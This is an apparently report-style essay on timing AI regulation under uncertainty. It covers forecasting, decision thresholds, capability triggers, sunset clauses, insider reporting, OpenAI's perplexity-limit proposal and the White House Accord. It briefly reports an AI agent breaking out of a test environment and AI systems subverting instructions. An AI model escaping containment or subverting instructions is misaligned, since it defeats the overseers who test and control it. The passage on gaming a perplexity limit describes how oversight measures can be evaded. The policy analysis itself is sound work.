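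AI systems have recently become good forecasters. According to AFP, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and no AI had won the contest, which is open to people and machines, before. Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

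AI forecasters would help regulators mainly by answering a large number of questions. An agency could ask one about every product it oversees and repeat the questions each morning, which no human panel would agree to do. But the contests only test questions that resolve within months. Bots built on the same few models may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who work separately.

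### The dispute over waiting

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described two ways to ease the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Governments and companies can agree on measures that start when new evidence of a risk appears, or they can require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. A safety requirement doesn't remove uncertainty about the risk, but it delays the model's release until people resolve that uncertainty.

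The case for waiting is that regulators can learn more before they write rules, and bad rules tend to stay in force. In 1973 US regulators banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of sonic booms. The ban limited speed instead of noise, so it also covered quieter designs, and it was still in force when President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The EU's compute threshold has a similar weakness, since it is also based on something easy to measure instead of what people fear. A regulator who had waited until 2025 would have known about reasoning models and might have chosen a different measure.

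Waiting also has drawbacks, because harm may occur in the meantime and companies and users come to depend on whatever the law allows, which is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. The first serious accident may also be the main source of information about the risk. In that case, a government that waits for evidence will get it only after the accident, and the public will then be unprotected for the whole lead time.

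Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when a choice can't be undone, keeping the alternative open has a value of its own. Both sides of the dispute over AI regulation can use this result. A company can't take back a model's weights once it publishes them, so there is reason to be cautious about release. Legislators also have reason to be cautious, because repealing a law may take decades, as the supersonic ban shows. The result most strongly favours restricting AI where the harm would be harder to reverse than the law.

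Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be disastrous. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one.

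Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 30% chance of causing a disaster each year. After one year without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 15%, after three years to 8%, and after five to 4%. An industry that adopts the technology in year five therefore takes a much smaller risk than one that adopts it at once.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is best to adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. This is the opposite of the usual argument that a country must hurry because AI is improving so fast. Companies left alone adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they might do. A uniform rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough.

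The conclusion depends heavily on how society learns about a technology's dangers. If people discover them mainly by using the technology, slower adoption also means slower learning. Each new foundation model may have dangers that the last one lacked, so three years of using GPT-4 without incident is little evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe. The adoption model also offers little help with a company that trains a dangerous system and uses it only internally.

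### A rule for deciding, with numbers

A government should act now if the harm it expects to prevent by acting early is greater than the cost it expects to impose if the danger turns out not to be real. For a government that will know the truth in a year, this becomes:

act now if p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real. B is the harm that acting now rather than in a year would prevent, minus the rule's cost. C is the cost of the rule if the danger isn't real.

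Suppose B is $20 billion and C is $3 billion. If p is 10%, acting now prevents $2 billion of harm on average and wastes $2.7 billion, so the government should wait. If p is 20%, the figures are $4 billion and $2.4 billion, so it should act. The break-even point is C/(B + C), or 13%.

| Hypothetical situation | B | C | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needless rule ends after one year | $20 billion | $3 billion | 13% |
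| A needless rule stays for five years | $20 billion | $15 billion | 43% |
| The harm is fifty times as large, and a needless rule ends after one year | $1,000 billion | $3 billion | 0.3% |

People who agree about the danger can disagree about when to regulate because they have different views of how easily governments repeal bad laws. Someone who expects a needless rule to last five years needs more than three times as much evidence before acting.

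The last row contains the most difficult part of the dispute. When the possible harm is enormous, even a tiny probability justifies acting, and forecasters can't measure tiny probabilities well. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. No record of past accuracy can show which group is closer. B counts only the harm a rule would prevent, so a law that companies can easily avoid has a B near zero, however terrible the danger. Critics therefore go too far when they say this reasoning could justify almost any rule.

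Some measures are worthwhile under almost any forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, but they still favour policies that reduce uncertainty and strengthen society's defences. A duty to report serious incidents is a small burden if AI proves harmless, and it helps governments find out sooner if AI proves harmful.

### Triggers and if-then commitments

A trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that brings a rule or safeguard into force. It lets a government debate the rule before the rule is needed. Legislators still have to foresee what kinds of abilities would be dangerous, but they don't have to predict when AI will acquire them.

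The trigger has to be low enough to leave time for the rule to take effect:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If AI became dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, for example, these would be the latest safe triggers:

| Time from trigger to binding rule | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1 hour | 9 hours |
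| 6 months | 31 hours | 55 hours |

A government that starts drafting a law only when the trigger is reached has to set that trigger at one hour, which frontier models passed long ago. If it passes the law beforehand and gives companies six months to comply, it can set the trigger at 31 hours. That is much closer to the dangerous level, so the government is less likely to impose the rule unnecessarily.

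Companies already use something similar. In their safety frameworks, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. One example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, a company can ask novices to carry out simulated versions of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed. This kind of test measures the danger more directly than a general capability score does, but the trial with 153 novices shows that it can be slow and leave a wide margin of error.

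If the margin of error is too wide to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, regulators have to decide what happens by default. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not have shown whether the model had passed a 31-hour trigger. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons risk, though it had not established that it had. This default protects the public while the tests are uncertain and gives companies a reason to improve them, whereas waiting for proof would reward companies for testing badly.

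Tests also become less reliable as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's earlier tasks became unreliable above 16 hours, so a law that named those tasks could not have enforced a 31-hour trigger. A safer law would name the ability and let an expert body choose the current test.

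A voluntary trigger is also weaker because the company can change it. OpenAI said in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a company in a race, but it means the least careful developer can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. A legal trigger would apply to every developer.

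### Review dates, sunset clauses and powers to amend

A review date obliges someone to reconsider a rule. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to check the list of high-risk purposes every year and review the whole Act every four years from 2029. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, four years contain 13 doublings. Only the yearly check could therefore keep up with the technology, but it produces a recommendation, which someone then has to turn into law.

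A sunset clause is stronger because the rule expires unless legislators renew it. This reduces the harm from a mistake, which lowered the break-even probability from 43% to 13% in the example above. However, legislators often renew rules by habit. Sixteen surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two several times until they lapsed in 2020. A good rule can also expire because of an unrelated dispute. This matters more if companies would drop the safeguard at once.

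Legislators can also let a regulator change a number or a list without a new law, as the EU did with its compute threshold. But the regulator may not use this power. The Commission has had it since the Act took effect and still hasn't raised the threshold. A default could help, such as a threshold that rises by a fixed percentage each year unless the regulator gives reasons to stop it. The threshold would then rise even if the regulator did nothing.

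### Evidence from inside companies

All of these designs work better if the regulator learns of a change early. Public benchmark scores arrive on release day or later, so governments need information from developers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. It recommends that governments arrange confidential reporting of four: how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their research spending goes to capital instead of staff. To protect trade secrets, governments could publish only industry totals.

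Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough, but that combinations can be informative. If a company uses AI for more of its important decisions while the number of defects in AI-written work also rises, the case for intervening is stronger than if only one of these were happening. They also warn that faster AI research may not speed up the institutions that have to respond. Rapid progress might lead those institutions to impose hasty, overly broad restrictions, or it might get them to pay attention.

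Anthropic published figures of this kind in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Voluntary figures are useful, but the company chooses the definitions and can stop publishing whenever the numbers look bad. A legal duty to publish would fix both problems, provided somebody checks the figures.

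Outside evaluators who work within a company can do some of that checking. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's in October, and compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says these groups publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

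AI evaluators have less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests, because they work for private organisations and depend on the AI company's continued permission. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change.

The terms of access determine how much an assessor can tell the public. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Without that right, readers would not have known how much was missing. A government could require companies to give a regulator the full version in confidence, which would still protect trade secrets from rivals.

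### Testing a trigger: OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that could serve as a shared trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is another way to express the loss L in a scaling law:

perplexity = e^L

Lower perplexity means better predictions. If L is 0.8, perplexity is about 2.2, so the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely options.

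Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI also published its own values of L, the logarithm of perplexity, for the first time. L is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models.

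On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, the limits can't yet bind anyone.

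Perplexity has advantages as a trigger for regulation. It saturates more slowly than a benchmark, and a developer can forecast it before a training run and measure it before anyone uses the model. A METR employee, speaking personally, called it much better than compute alone, because more efficient methods account for a large part of recent acceleration. A compute threshold misses those gains, but perplexity reflects the ones that improve pretraining.

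Pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, that gap is about 18 months of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that loss on OpenAI's own chart changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have allowed nearly all the progress that OpenAI made from 2023 to late 2025, including reasoning models. Apart from GPT-4.5, the first model it would have affected is GPT-5.3, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

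The number isn't tied to any danger either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A regulator could see that a model had reached 0.75 without learning whether it could design a weapon. Pachocki acknowledges this gap between the score and tests that a company could act on. Another admitted difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, the E of the Chinchilla formula. Going from 0.8 to 0.75 removes half of the avoidable error if that floor is 0.7, but only a sixth if it is 0.5.

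Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

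A company could game a limit on perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the simple example of a very capable model trained never to output the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text that contains a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. Everyone would notice this trick, but a company could make subtler changes to its training data or to the way it divides text into tokens. Other changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, might distort the measure unintentionally. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

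A limit on the perplexity of released models also leaves companies free to keep improving their methods. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated, methods would become 2.8 times as efficient during a one-year limit. If the compute available for the largest runs also kept growing 4.6-fold a year, companies would have the equivalent of 13 times as much compute when the limit ended as when it began. Progress could then jump, or someone could steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues answer that the delay would still give more time for safety work, and that a limit could end gradually or not at all. Overall they favour the proposal, though they would prefer one that also restricted research into better methods.

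Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, including compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Deciding which work counts is difficult because a company could relabel its research as safety work. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activities than miss important ones, and note that the easiest definition to enforce would count everything an AI company does.

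Perplexity therefore looks more suitable as an alarm than as a limit. An unusually large drop could oblige a company to notify a regulator and run specific tests for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine which safeguards apply. Companies could still game the measure, but they would gain less, because a company that hid a drop would avoid only some tests. Reinforcement learning would need a separate alarm. OpenAI's conduct suggests using incidents, which would require no scale. The company reports that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September. Incidents are easy to define and hard to dispute, but they trigger safeguards only after something has gone wrong.

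### The White House Accord

Altman presented the perplexity proposal as a way to carry out an existing promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

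The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
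| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The Accord's first deadlines come very fast, three months after the signing, which is less time than one doubling takes at the 3.6-month pace. The Accord also requires no forecast, because the companies have to set up the controls whether or not their next model is dangerous.

The Accord achieves that speed by creating no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The Accord mentions possible future laws but does not specify any event that would trigger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

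The outside auditors could still check the numbers and look for gaming, which the perplexity proposal assigns to no one. To do this, they would need access to the companies' training code and data. Stan notes that no date has been set for them to finish their work. Congress could also turn the four layers into law later, and having auditors already in place would shorten the lead time for a binding rule.
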